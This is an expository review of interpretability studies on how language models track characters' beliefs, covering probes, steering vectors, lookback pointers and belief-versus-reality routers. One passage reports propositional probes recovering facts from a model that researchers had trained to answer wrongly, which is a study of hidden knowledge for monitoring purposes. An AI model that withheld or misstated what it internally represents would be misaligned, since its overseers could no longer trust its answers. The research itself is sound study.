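The last direction doubled Mistral's score on false beliefs. It came from the probe that predicted both labels at once, and it points towards the last row of the table about Noor, where the sentence is false in fact and she is out of date. Unlike the probe for Noor's view alone, this probe could succeed using only two separate signals, one for whether the sentence is true in fact and one for whether she is out of date, because each row has a different combination of them. The push may therefore have worked mainly by making the model treat the character as out of date.

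DeepSeek's scores fit that explanation well. The model more often answered that characters were mistaken, but it did not get better at distinguishing false beliefs from true ones. Its score on false beliefs rose by 27 points and its score on true beliefs fell by 10, while the share of scenarios in which it got both right rose only from 37% to 38%.

Mistral improved on both kinds of story together, from 31% to 58%. But a constant push towards the false belief could also produce this improvement if Mistral already favored that belief slightly more when the character had missed the event. The push would then change many of the answers in those stories without changing the answers in the true-belief stories.

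The same directions also had some effect on other questions. When Mistral predicted what a character would do, the direction found with the belief questions raised its score for false beliefs from 30% to 40%. When it inferred a belief from an action, the score for false beliefs rose from 22% to 38%, but the score for true beliefs fell from 91% to 73%. The signal therefore seems useful for more than one kind of question, which would also be true of a signal for "out of date".

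### Model size, training and wording

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) repeated the probing on 12 Llama 2 and Pythia models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. It used the same kind of labels and the same BigToM stories, but probed the activations passed from one layer to the next instead of those of individual attention heads.

Probes for the oracle's view were close to 100% accurate from the first layers onward. Probes for the character's view did badly in the early layers and improved in the middle ones. They also did better with larger models, reaching about 80% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 but only about 60% for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, which was trained on much less text. Further training on conversations or instructions raised accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 26 in a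 Pythia model of similar size, but made little difference to the largest Llama 2.

(The paper's explanation of the labels has a slip. It says that Noor will believe the pitcher contains almond milk if she does not see the swap. If the researchers had labelled the data that way, the character's view would have matched the oracle's, and the two sets of probes would not have performed so differently.)

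The order of the layers fits equally well with a model that first computes whether the sentence is true and then flips the answer if Noor's information is out of date, and with one that needs several layers to compute what Noor believes.

The results for the oracle are less impressive than they look, because the probe may not need a model that follows the facts. A probe on the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, reached 95% accuracy, but a Pythia model of the same size did little better than guessing about where objects were in Drożdż and Heilbron's stories. In Noor's story, the true sentence names the milk mentioned in the swap and the false one names the milk mentioned before it, so the probe could succeed by detecting which part of the story the sentence resembles.

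Bortoletto and colleagues ran two checks for spurious patterns. They shuffled the labels at random, and the probes' accuracy fell to chance. The probes generally kept most of their accuracy when the researchers reduced the activations to between 2 and 1,000 directions of greatest variation. The researchers conclude that the probes read structured representations of belief.

The shuffled labels are weak support for this, because a probe trained on random labels learns nothing that could help it predict other random labels. The second check is better evidence that the probes weren't fitting noise in thousands of numbers. But a signal that Noor's information is out of date would pass both checks, because it is neither noise nor an accident of the probe.

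The wording of the text affected the character probes more than the oracle probes. Ten random tokens before the added sentence lowered the character probes' accuracy, as did an irrelevant sentence from another story and, unexpectedly, a note that the added sentence referred to the end of the story. Stating at the start that Noor believed the pitcher contained oat milk raised their accuracy. The oracle probes' accuracy stayed at about 95% or higher. This is good evidence that these models' information about characters was fragile, although the oracle's task may have been easier to begin with.

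Bortoletto and colleagues also found a more effective way to steer the models. They ran each model on a story followed by the right belief and then on the same story followed by the wrong one, subtracted the second activations from the first, and averaged the differences over many stories. Adding this average to the activations while the model answered new questions raised the score of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 84% to 97% on true beliefs, from 56% to 94% on false beliefs, and from 47% to 91% on both together.

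A tendency to say that characters are mistaken can't explain gains on both kinds of story. But the researchers added the same vector to every story, so it could not have contained what Noor believed about the milk. The model must already have had enough information to answer. With only two options, that information could have been just the facts and whether Noor's knowledge of them was out of date.

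Some of the gain may be unrelated to beliefs, because steering could help simply by stopping a model from nearly always picking the same option. Before steering, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 44% on true beliefs, 44% on false beliefs and 44% on both together, so in each scenario it got both questions right or both wrong. The chat version scored 56%, 56% and 55%. Since 44 and 56 add up to 100, one model may have nearly always picked the first option and the other the second.

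### Probes that name the content

A better probe for this purpose would output what Noor believes instead of classifying a sentence about it. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built similar probes for ordinary facts. Given a text about Carol and Samuel, their propositional probes produce a list such as "Carol lives in Italy" and "Samuel works as a cleaner".

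The method has two stages. First, simple probes find the names, countries, foods and jobs in the activations. Each probe outputs one of 14 to 60 possible values, or "none". The second stage pairs each country, food or job with the name whose binding marker matches it best.

To find where in the activations the markers are, the researchers took a text about two people and moved both people's markers to the midpoint between them, so that the model could only guess which country belonged to whom. They then calculated which pairs of small changes, one at a name and one at a country, would make the model answer correctly again. If F(x, y) is the average probability of the right answer after changes x and y, then F(0, 0) is about 0.5. The matrix of second derivatives ∇ₓ∇ᵧF shows which changes work together. Changing the activations along its 50 most important directions, out of 5,120, was enough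 to swap which person went with which country.

The probes were trained on simple sentences and tested on a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2. Each text contained six facts about two people. The table compares the probes with asking the model directly. "Overlap" is the number of facts that appear in both the list produced and the correct list, divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two lists.

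| Text | All six right: asking | All six right: probes | Overlap: asking | Overlap: probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 100% | 97% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 93% | 55% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish | 40% | 26% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Simple sentences, told to "answer the opposite" | 7% | 98% | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short stories, told to "answer the opposite" | 4% | 55% | 0.48 | 0.90 |
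| Stories in Spanish, after training to answer wrongly | 0% | 9% | 0.00 | 0.68 |

When Feng and colleagues used random directions for the pairing stage, the overlap on simple sentences fell to 0.33, about what they would get by pairing the facts with the two names at random.

The last row best shows the difference between storing information and using it. The researchers trained the model to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly, and it always did, but its activations still contained most of the facts. The instruction to answer the opposite is a weaker test, because a model has to represent the right answer to give the opposite one. Feng and colleagues' results show that a wrong answer about Sally doesn't necessarily mean that the model fails to represent what she thinks.

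No published study seems to have applied propositional probes to attributed beliefs. Feng and colleagues used only names, countries, foods and jobs. Dai and colleagues also used ordinary facts about people when they compared their own method of reading bindings with propositional probes.

Such a probe would be much less likely to succeed by elimination, because it would have to pick "oat milk" from dozens of possibilities. But finding that the model had paired Noor with oat milk would not be enough to show her belief, since she also poured it. In Feng and colleagues' probes, the kind of word determines the relation, so a country means "lives in" and a job means "works as". In Noor's story, her belief and the truth are both kinds of milk, so the probe would need another way to identify her belief.

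The method would also have to track changes, which Feng and colleagues leave for future work. It would have to handle more characters too. In a text with three people, their measure of matching did not clearly separate the second from the third.

### From a model's own beliefs to Noor's

Philosophers have also asked what a representation needs, besides being readable by a probe, to count as a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, a model's representation of what is true should usually be right, fit together logically, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the model does. They argue that researchers can go wrong by relying on any one of these alone.

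The four criteria were written for a model's own beliefs, where it is reasonable to look for a verdict of "true" or "false" on a sentence. A verdict about Noor's beliefs is different because a model can derive it from its own view of the facts. In a story with two kinds of milk, a model that reverses its own verdict whenever Noor's information is out of date could meet all four criteria without storing what she believes.

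Accuracy has to mean agreement with what the character believes, even when the belief is false. The three kinds of milk would be a good test of coherence. Noor knows that the pitcher holds only one kind at a time, so a model that marks both soy and oat milk as true for her has given her contradictory beliefs. But the model must not make characters more coherent than they are. Susi can think that the ball and the rattle are in different boxes, and a model that corrected this would be wrong about her.

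The criterion of use carries over most easily, since researchers can change the activations and see how the answer changes in either case. They would need to change the content of Noor's belief as the model represents it, for example from oat to soy milk, and check that the model's answer about Noor's belief changes to match while its answer about what is in the pitcher stays the same. The steering experiments changed only how readily the models gave one of two answers.

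Uniformity needs the largest addition, because a probe for attributed beliefs should work for different believers as well as different subjects. Zhu et al. and Bortoletto et al. trained probes only for the main character and the oracle. In Noor's story, nobody else can be wrong about the milk, so the signal could represent only that someone is mistaken, without being tied to her. The OLMo 2 model that predicted Marta might look in the garage seems to have represented little more than that. Researchers could check by testing the probe on the coworker, who made the swap and knows that the pitcher contains almond milk.

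## The lookback experiments: pointers to a believer and to what is believed

Probes can detect information about Noor's beliefs in a model's activations, but they don't show how the model gets from the story to its answer. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced most of this process for some very simple stories. They found that the last token before the answer first contains a marker for where in the story the answer is, and contains the answer itself only late in the computation.

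In one of the stories, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The right answer to what Carla believes the cup contains is "coffee", but for Bob it is "unknown", because the prompt states that characters have beliefs only about what they do themselves or can observe.

The researchers built a dataset of such stories, called CausalToM, from 103 names, 21 containers and 23 things to put in them. Patching requires pairs of stories that differ in one controlled way, but changing one detail of a story in an existing test can spoil the plot. One BigToM story, for example, involves a flood and a gate that releases the water, and the rest makes no sense if the gate stays closed.

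The experiments used Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, all 2024 models trained to follow instructions. These models were right about 88% to 97% of the time, whether or not the story said who could see whom. Most smaller models did much worse. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, for instance, scored 35% on the basic stories and 9% on those that said who could see whom. Each patching experiment used 80 examples that the model had answered correctly, so the results describe how these models succeed but don't explain why others fail.

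### How the model finds the coffee

The model first gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, an internal marker of whether it was the first or second of its kind to appear. Bob, the bottle and the beer are marked as first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee as second. The model then uses these IDs in two steps that Prakash and colleagues call lookbacks.

In a lookback, the model copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, goes to an earlier token, next to something the model may need later, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. Attention at the later token finds the address that matches the pointer and brings the payload forward. If r is the activation at the later token and s is the activation at the earlier one,

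attention from the later token to the earlier one ∝ exp((Qr) · (Ks) / √d)

Q and K are learned matrices, and d is the dimension of the vectors Qr and Ks. The result is large when the pointer in r matches the address in s. Other learned matrices determine what the model copies from the earlier token.

The binding lookback identifies the right drink. At "coffee", the model stores the IDs of the matching character and container, (2, 2), as an address. With it, the model stores a payload, the coffee's own ID, which is 2 because coffee is the second drink. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer", receives the pointer (2, 2). This pointer matches the address at "coffee", so the model copies the drink's ID to the last token.

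In the answer lookback, the drink's ID becomes the pointer. It leads back to the second drink, and the model fetches the word "coffee". The table gives the approximate layers for each stage in Llama-3-70B.

| Layers | Token | What the activations contain |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Characters and containers in the story | Their ordering IDs |
| 33–38 | Drinks in the story | The IDs of the matching character and container, and the drink's own ID |
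| By 34 | Last token | The IDs of the character and container in the question |
| 34–52 | Last token | The ID of the right drink |
| After 56 | Last token | The drink itself |

These are the layers at which patching changed the answers as the researchers predicted. The information may also be present elsewhere.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn to do this because they process a story before the question appears. A model can store labelled information where it occurs and fetch it if a question requires it, instead of working out the answers to every possible question in advance.

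The account is less complete for the answer "unknown". A question about Bob and the cup produces the pointer (1, 2), which matches half of the address at "beer" and half of the address at "coffee". The published pseudocode has no rule for this case, although half of the possible questions about each basic story are of this kind.

### An answer from neither story

The best evidence for the pointer comes from copying the activation at the last token from one story into another. *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*, the researchers' conference slides, gives a pair of stories. In the original, Bob fills the bottle with beer, and then Carla fills the cup with coffee. In the other, Carla fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with water. Both end by asking what Carla believes the cup contains, so the right answer is coffee in the original and tea in the other.

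The researchers copied the activation from the tea story into the coffee story, one layer at a time. The table shows what the model should then answer, depending on what the activation contains.

| What the copied activation contains | New answer |
|---|---|
| The drink's place in the order | Beer |
| The names "Carla" and "cup" | Coffee, as before |
| The drink itself | Tea |

When the researchers copied the activation from layers 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer". When they copied it from layers after 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases.

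The model answered "beer", which was not the right answer to either question, and nobody in either story believes that the cup contains beer. The copied activation must have specified something like "the first drink", which was tea in one story and beer in the other. If the model had been relying on the word "tea" at that stage, it would have answered "tea", and if it had been relying on Carla's name, it would have answered "coffee". Gur-Arieh and colleagues' direct pointers don't explain the answer either, because a pointer to "tea" would have no target in a story without tea.

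The researchers also found a limited set of directions in the activation that was enough to produce these effects. If h is the original activation, h′ is the one from the other story and P is a matrix that selects those directions, the patched activation is

Ph′ + (I − P)h

where I is the identity matrix, so everything outside those directions stays the same. Copying only this part gave the same results as copying the whole activation.

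This is strong evidence that the last token contains a position before it contains a drink. It doesn't show exactly what the model is counting, because each sentence introduces one character, one container and one drink, so "the first drink" is always "the drink in the first sentence". Zhou's experiments suggest that some models count facts, which would fit the second description.

### Swapping the addresses

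To test the binding lookback, Prakash and colleagues compared a story with a version with its two sentences in reverse order. They replaced the activations at "beer" and "coffee" in the original with the activations at the same words in the reversed version. This swapped the two words' order markers without changing the words. A question about Carla and the cup should now lead to the beer, because "beer" has the address (2, 2). The model did answer "beer", most reliably when the activations were replaced in layers 33 to 38. If the model had stored Carla's name beside "coffee" and searched for her name, the swap would have made no difference.

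They then swapped the markers on the characters and containers while holding the drinks' activations fixed, which also changed the answer to "beer". When they let the drinks' activations change too, the swap mostly had no effect, because the new markers reached both the pointer and the address, so the two still matched. Feng and Steinhardt had seen something similar when they swapped the markers on both names and attributes.

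In another experiment, the question asked about one character and the other character's container, so the model answered "unknown". When the researchers changed only the character's marker, the model named the drink in that container. This is the study's best evidence that models store the believer separately from the rest of the record, since the researchers could change whose belief the model looked up without changing the container or the drink.

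The other two models gave similar results, although for them the researchers copied only whole activations because of the computing cost.

### When one character can see the other

Some stories add two sentences, such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." Bob now knows that the cup contains coffee, so the model has to use Carla's part of the story to answer a question about Bob.

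Prakash and colleagues propose that the model does this with a third lookback, the visibility lookback. The model forms a marker at the sentence about who can see whom and copies it to later tokens. At those tokens, it uses the marker to look back at the sentence and retrieve information about the character who was seen.

In the example on the researchers' slides, Karen fills a flute with soda and Max fills a jar with coffee, and neither can see the other, so the model answers "unknown" when asked what Karen believes the jar contains. The researchers then copied in activations from the visibility sentences of another story, in which Carla can see Bob. The expected answer then becomes "coffee", which Max put in the jar. The story about Carla and Bob contains no coffee, so the copied activations could not have supplied the drink and could only have changed who the model treated as able to see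 whom.

The table shows when such changes had the expected effect in Llama-3-70B.

| Activations copied | Layers where the answer changed as expected |
|---|---|
| The sentences about who can see whom | 10–23 |
| The question and the answer prompt | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, copying only the visibility sentences or only the question was not enough. Copying only the visibility sentences changes the address but leaves the old pointer, while copying only the question does the reverse. Copying both keeps the address and pointer matched. This is good evidence for a lookback, because a signal that just moved from the sentence to the question would not obviously require both parts to change together.

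The researchers have not determined what the payload is, but they suspect it is the ordering ID of the character who was seen, which the model would then use to find the right drink. To investigate, they stopped the second visibility sentence from receiving information from earlier sentences. The patches then worked less often, even in layers where the model should already have identified both characters. This suggests that the second visibility sentence also takes in other information from the story, but the experiment does not show what that information is.

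When there are two characters and Bob can see Carla, the payload could be Carla's ID, the ID of her drink, or only a signal that Bob knows what is in both containers. In the last case, the model could look up what is in the cup and answer "coffee" instead of "unknown" without using Carla's knowledge.

A third character would help to distinguish these explanations. If Bob can see Carla but not Dan, a signal that Bob knows everything would produce wrong answers about Dan's container. Prakash and colleagues tried stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks. All three models could answer the questions when nobody could see anyone else, but none did so consistently when some characters could see others, so the researchers could not run the most useful test of the visibility lookback. Newer models may be accurate enough on these stories to make the test possible.

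### Knowledge and ignorance

No character in the main stories has a false belief, because nobody changes the contents of a container after filling it. The answer is always either the real contents or "unknown". The paper's conclusion describes a mechanism for "partial knowledge and false beliefs", but its only evidence about false beliefs comes from a smaller check on another dataset.

A system could answer every question in CausalToM from the facts and a record of who knows about which container. For a question about Carla and the cup, it would find what is in the cup, check whether Carla knows, and answer "coffee". For Bob, it would answer "unknown" if he had not seen Carla fill it. This is even easier than a two-place false-belief test, where a system that tracks only believers also has to rule out the real location.

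The patching results show something that the answers alone don't, which is that the model links a particular character, container and drink, and that changing the character's marker can change the answer. But the link could record that Carla filled the cup with coffee without representing this as something she believes. It resembles Butterfill and Apperly's registration, with the drink in the role of the place. Still, the model has stored more than a mark that Carla has a belief. It has stored a specific fact that it can use to answer a question about that belief.

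### True and false beliefs about milk

The check on another dataset used Llama-3-70B and the BigToM stories, including the one in which a coworker swaps Noor's oat milk for almond milk.

The researchers copied the activation at the last token of an unrelated story into a version of Noor's story where the right answer was "almond milk". The right answer to the unrelated story was "thrilling plot", the first of its two possible states. When they copied the activation at layers 33 to 51, the model's answer changed to "oat milk", the first state in Noor's story. When they copied it after layer 59, the answer changed to "thrilling plot". These layers are close to those in CausalToM, so the model again seems to move from a marker to an answer.

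The visibility results were similar. When the researchers swapped activations between true-belief and false-belief stories, the model switched to the other state. Copying activations from the sentence about what the character saw worked up to layer 17, copying those from the question worked after layer 26, and copying both sets worked throughout.

This extends the evidence to stories where a belief can differ from the facts. But "oat milk" was both the first state in the story and the state that was no longer true. The copied marker might have meant "the first state", as in the restaurant stories, or "the state before the change". It might also have meant only that the character was out of date, in which case the model could answer with whichever milk was not in the pitcher. Because the story has only two states, all three meanings would produce "oat milk". The restaurant stories don't have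 this problem, because both drinks are still where the characters put them.

Prakash and colleagues call the BigToM results preliminary. They could not repeat all their experiments with its stories. They also found that the model stored the markers in different directions in the two datasets, although the markers seemed to have the same function. A tool that detects or changes the pointer in restaurant stories may therefore not work on other stories, even if the model solves both kinds in a similar way.

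### Longer stories

The researchers repeated the basic experiments on Qwen2.5-14B with three characters, three containers and three drinks, and found the same two lookbacks. But three is still a small number, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who include one of the lookback researchers, found that order is much less reliable in the middle of longer lists.

They also separated the items with filler sentences that named nobody. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, a small Gemma model kept almost no information about the order of items in the first half of the list, apart from the first item. Retrieval by name also became weaker. Characters in a novel may be separated by much more text than this, so the restaurant stories probably show the simplest version of what a model does when it reads a novel.

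### Storing the parts and working out the belief

According to the lookback account, a model works out a character's belief partly while reading the story and partly when asked about it. It links Carla, the cup and the coffee as it reads, but it selects the coffee as the answer only when the question is about Carla and the cup.

The layout of the stories may encourage this. In the published examples, the sentences about who can see whom come after both characters have filled their containers. The activations at "coffee" cannot depend on later words, so they cannot encode that Bob saw Carla. If the story opened with Bob being able to see everything Carla did, the model could store Bob's knowledge at "coffee". Comparing the two layouts would show whether it does.

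Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found that a model reading about objects that move between boxes also tends to work out their locations late. Probes trained on the last token of a question about one box identified its contents with nearly 90% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. Probes for the locations of all the objects stayed below 30%, where guessing would give about 12%. The researchers also found no running record in the activations at the sentences where objects moved. The model seemed to collect the relevant facts once the question had specified a box.

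Their study is also the closest to an independent replication of the lookback, although it concerns boxes rather than beliefs. When a text included an instruction to put a new object in a box, CodeLlama-13B used order markers much as Prakash and colleagues describe. Copying the activation at the last token into the model's run on a text with different objects could make the model name the object in the corresponding place in that text.

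Removing an object worked differently. The model put a tag on the object that made it less likely to name that object for any box. If there were pills in two boxes and the text said to remove the pill from one, CodeLlama-13B also lost track of the other pill 56% of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B did so 27% of the time. In a false-belief story, Anne might take the marble out of the basket while Sally is away, so Sally still thinks it is there. A tag that isn't tied to one box may not be tied to what one person saw either, so the model might fail to answer "marble" when asked what Sally thinks is in the basket. Tang and colleagues did not test beliefs, but their result makes this worth testing.

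*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) supports the same general view. After a text swaps two things, the model rebinds the relevant ones when it answers and does not seem to rebuild its record of the whole situation.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested two newer models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, on questions about what one character thinks another thinks, with up to four levels of nesting. When the models answered correctly, hiding the paragraph with the event that supported the answer made that answer at least 160,000 times less probable. Many wrong answers would have been right for a simpler question that left out some of the characters. Most of these answers depended on the paragraph that supported the answer to the simpler question, so in those cases the models had used evidence from the wrong character's perspective.

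Such errors would make sense if models answer by looking back at the story and sometimes use the wrong pointer. But hiding a paragraph shows only which part of the story the answer depends on, not whether the model used ordering IDs to find that part.

In *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (2026), six models reliably identified what a character currently believed but struggled to identify beliefs the character had given up. The earlier text was still available to them, so they may have had difficulty finding the right part of it.

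Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, use the lookback to explain how models infer a belief from what a character saw. They tested this step by changing what the story said the character could see, and the models' answers changed accordingly. This result fits a lookback but doesn't confirm one, because they did not trace the step in the activations. They also argue that models don't need this lookback when the text states a belief outright, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue".

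### Does a pointer represent what it points to?

Between layers 34 and 52, the last token carries a pointer to the second drink. The pointer would be the same if Carla had filled the cup with tea or soup. On a strict view, the model at this stage tracks where to find Carla's belief but does not yet represent what she believes. The pointer also changes meaning when it is moved to another story, whereas a record of "coffee" should still mean coffee there.

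A more generous view is that a pointer that reliably leads to the right content is one way to represent it. A library shelf number doesn't describe a book, and it may lead to a different book in another library, but a librarian who has the number and the shelves can find the book. Similarly, the model has the word "coffee" in its activations throughout, along with the markers for Carla and the cup, so the last token doesn't need its own copy of the word until the model has to answer.

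Ravulapalli and Chadha distinguish between a value and an address that helps the model find it. The activation at a name can contain an address for a value that appears only later in the text, but it cannot contain the value itself. So even if a probe can't read the value from the name, the name may still help the model retrieve it. Likewise, showing that an activation helps to retrieve "coffee" does not show that "coffee" is stored there.

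The two views differ mainly in how much of the model they consider. The last token alone contains only an index until the answer lookback. The activations as a whole differ between a story in which Carla has coffee and one in which she has tea, and the model uses that difference to answer. The generous view seems better for this question, because the model never answers from the last token alone. People can also know what someone believes without having it in mind at every moment.

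Accepting that view settles whether the model has the content, but not whether it treats the content as a belief. The pointer leads to a word in a sentence about Carla filling a cup, and the model could use the same pointer to answer a factual question such as "What does the cup contain?" All the questions in CausalToM are about what someone believes, so the experiments can't show whether the model would use a different mechanism to answer factual questions.

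A story in which the two answers differ would be more informative. Suppose Bob fills a cup with coffee and then replaces it with tea while Carla watches. After she leaves, he replaces the tea with water. Carla thinks the cup contains tea, which is neither the first drink nor the last. Bob poured all three, so the model can't get the answer from who poured which drink. Suppose researchers then copied the pointer from this story into another with three different drinks. If the model answered with the second drink, that would show it had selected a particular drink for Carla, because a pointer that meant only that she was out of date would not favor the second drink over the first. The researchers would also have to vary which drink she saw last, so that the model could not succeed by always choosing the middle one.

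## The slot and router experiments: separating a believed value from the question of whose it is

Unlike the restaurant stories, the texts that Steele and colleagues gave to models contain a belief that differs from the truth, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red". Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters mostly answer blue when asked about Anna and red when asked about the cup.

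A model could store the believed colour and the real colour with labels attached, so that blue is recorded as something Anna believes. Or it could store both colours in the same way and select which one to read when it reaches the question. Steele and colleagues argue for the second. They use "value slot" for the activation directions that carry a colour, and "router" for the directions that select the belief or the reality.

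### Finding the directions that control an answer

Most of the numbers in a token's activation have nothing to do with the colour of a cup. To find the part that matters, Steele and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method by Atticus Geiger and colleagues. Suppose Anna believes the cup is blue in one text and green in another. The search then works as follows:

1. Choose a layer and a token, and start with a few random directions.
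2. Copy the part of the activation that lies along those directions from the second text into the first, and leave the rest alone.
3. Check how much probability the model now gives to "green".
4. Adjust the directions to raise that probability, without changing the model, and repeat.
5. Test the final directions on new pairs of texts.

The copying in step 2 uses the formula from the lookback experiments, with P = RRᵀ. The columns of R are the directions, which are perpendicular to each other and have length 1.

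A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), used the same search and needed very few directions to make a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model give a cup's colour in a painting instead of its real colour. One learned direction worked 88% of the time, two worked 97% and four always worked. But a single random direction worked 58% of the time, and so did the average difference between the two kinds of text, although Bortoletto and colleagues had steered models successfully with that kind of vector.

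Random directions can do so well that a raw success rate means little. Steele and colleagues therefore report a transfer score when they test whether the directions for one kind of answer also control another. A score of 0 means the directions do no better than random ones, and 1 means they control the second kind of answer as fully as the first.

### Beliefs the text states and beliefs the model must infer

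A story can state what Anna believes or leave the reader to work it out. In the second kind, two people paint the cup different colours and Anna sees only one of them do it, so she should think the cup is the colour that person used.

The directions that controlled answers about stated beliefs also controlled answers about inferred ones, and vice versa. In models without instruction training, the transfer scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.97. In the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, directions for inferred beliefs transferred to stated ones at 0.89, but directions for stated beliefs transferred to inferred ones at only 0.47.

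The models arrived at inferred and stated beliefs differently, however. When they had to infer Anna's belief from which painter she saw, changing the painter switched the answer to the other colour in about 99% of cases in each of three models. When the text stated her belief, adding a sentence about what she saw left the answer unchanged in 100% of cases for two Qwen models and 95% for Mistral-7B.

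The researchers tested GPT-4o mini on 80 stories in which someone repaints a cup after the story states what colour Anna believes it is. If Anna saw the repainting, the model gave the new colour 91% of the time. If she missed it, the model kept the stated colour 84% of the time. The model's answers therefore usually replaced Anna's old belief when she saw new evidence, and didn't just repeat the last colour in the text. The experiment tested only the answers of one model.

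These results are good evidence that models use what a character saw. They are weaker evidence of belief, because a registration with a colour in place of a location would produce the same answers. It would link Anna, the cup, and the colour the cup had when she last encountered it. Elimination may also produce these answers. If the second coat covers the first, a system could give the cup's real colour when Anna saw the last painter and the other colour when she didn't.

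### One slot for beliefs and facts

To test whether the slot contains a label for belief, the researchers searched for directions at the word "blue" that controlled the answer about Anna. They then used the same directions at the word "red" to change the answer about reality. If the model stored believed colours in a special form, this transfer should have failed, but it scored 0.87 to 0.95 in three model families, compared with 0.03 for random directions. The results were similar at five layers, and with materials instead of colours.

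The model stores the colour Anna believes and the cup's actual colour in the same form but at separate words in the text, so "slot" does not mean a single storage place that beliefs and facts share. Changing the colour at "blue" changes the model's answer about what Anna thinks, and changing it at "red" changes its answer about the cup.

This is fairly strong evidence that the model represents the content of Anna's belief, not just that she is wrong. There were four possible colours, and the model's answer about Anna followed whichever one the researchers copied in. The steering in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, could have worked by making the model treat the character's information as out of date.

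It is a modest achievement, though, because the text contains the colour. A model could pass by copying the right word from the text, much as models could repeat the claim after "Mary believes that", although choosing the right word is harder than repeating it.

However, an ordinary probe trained on the activations at the colour words could predict whether the colour came from the sentence about Anna or the sentence about reality. It was right every time, from layer 1 to layer 28 of the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B. So the information about belief is present at the colour word, but not in the directions that carry the colour.

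The perfect score is not very surprising. The word "believes" comes a few words earlier and attention can bring it forward, so a probe could succeed by detecting that word. But if both colours are stored in the same form, the model probably needs some signal to tell which one answers a question about Anna's belief. In the lookback account, an address next to the information does this. The signal the probe found could be that address, but nobody has changed it to see whether the model then gives the wrong colour.

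### Routers at the question

The researchers next looked for the part of the activation at the end of the question that selects a colour. To make sure they were not just copying in an answer, they took the activation from a separate text about a different object with a different colour, such as one in which someone believes a hat is green. They copied part of it into the end of a neutral question about the cup, which the model would normally answer with the real colour, red.

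If the copied part contained a colour, the model should answer "green". If it contained only an instruction to read out a belief, the model should answer "blue", which appears nowhere in the text about the hat. The model answered with the believed colour of the cup in every case. Conversely, copying from a text about reality made the model give the cup's real colour when it would otherwise have given Anna's belief.

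The directions for these two effects differed. The table compares them with the slot. A score near 1 means belief and reality share directions, and a score near 0 means they use separate ones.

| Where the directions are | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot, at the colour word | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Routers, at the end of the question | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Each router score is the higher of the two transfer scores, one for each direction. Before testing Mistral and OLMo, the researchers decided to count any score below 0.30 as separate.

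They also removed each router from the model's activations during an ordinary run, without copying anything in. The table shows how often the model still gave the right colour.

| Model | Question | Before | After removing its router |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | What Anna believes | 95.6% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | What is real | 100% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | What Anna believes | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | What is real | 77% | 2% |

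Removing a router caused systematic errors. Without the router for belief, the models tended to give the real colour when asked what Anna believed, and without the router for reality, they tended to give Anna's colour when asked about the real one. Removing the other router in each case, or eight random directions, made almost no difference.

In the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B, the router for "believes" also worked in texts that used "reckons" or "is convinced" instead.

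One control failed. If a question already leads the model to give Anna's belief, copying in the router for belief should change nothing, but in the Qwen models it sometimes disrupted the answer. The researchers think the text they copied from produced slightly unusual activations. Mistral still answered correctly about two-thirds of the time, hardly more often than with random directions, so the control was uninformative there. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen models were also unreliable to begin with, answering both kinds of question well enough on only one of five samples of stories, while the 14-billion-parameter model did so on all five.

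The disrupted answers are a reason to doubt that the copied directions contain only an instruction to read out a belief. They don't undo the main result, because noise in the activations would not explain why the model kept choosing the believed colour of the right object. But the texts are very short and nearly identical in form, and nobody knows whether the same directions would work in a story of ordinary length.

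### Could the search have found something the model does not use?

A search for directions that change a model's answer may find ones that the model itself doesn't use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how. Imagine an activation with only two numbers. The first differs between the two texts, but no later part of the model uses it. The second could change the answer, but it normally doesn't because it is the same in both texts.

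Say the activation is (−1, 0) in the first text and (1, 0) in the second. Copying either number alone from the second text into the first has no effect. But copying along the diagonal between the two axes turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The second number was 0 in both texts and is now 1, so the search has created a signal that the model didn't have, and the answer may change as a result.

Steele and colleagues offer the removal experiment as evidence against this. It helps but isn't decisive, because a misleading direction could also pass the test. In the same example, removing the diagonal direction turns (−1, 0) into (−½, ½), which changes the second number as well as the first.

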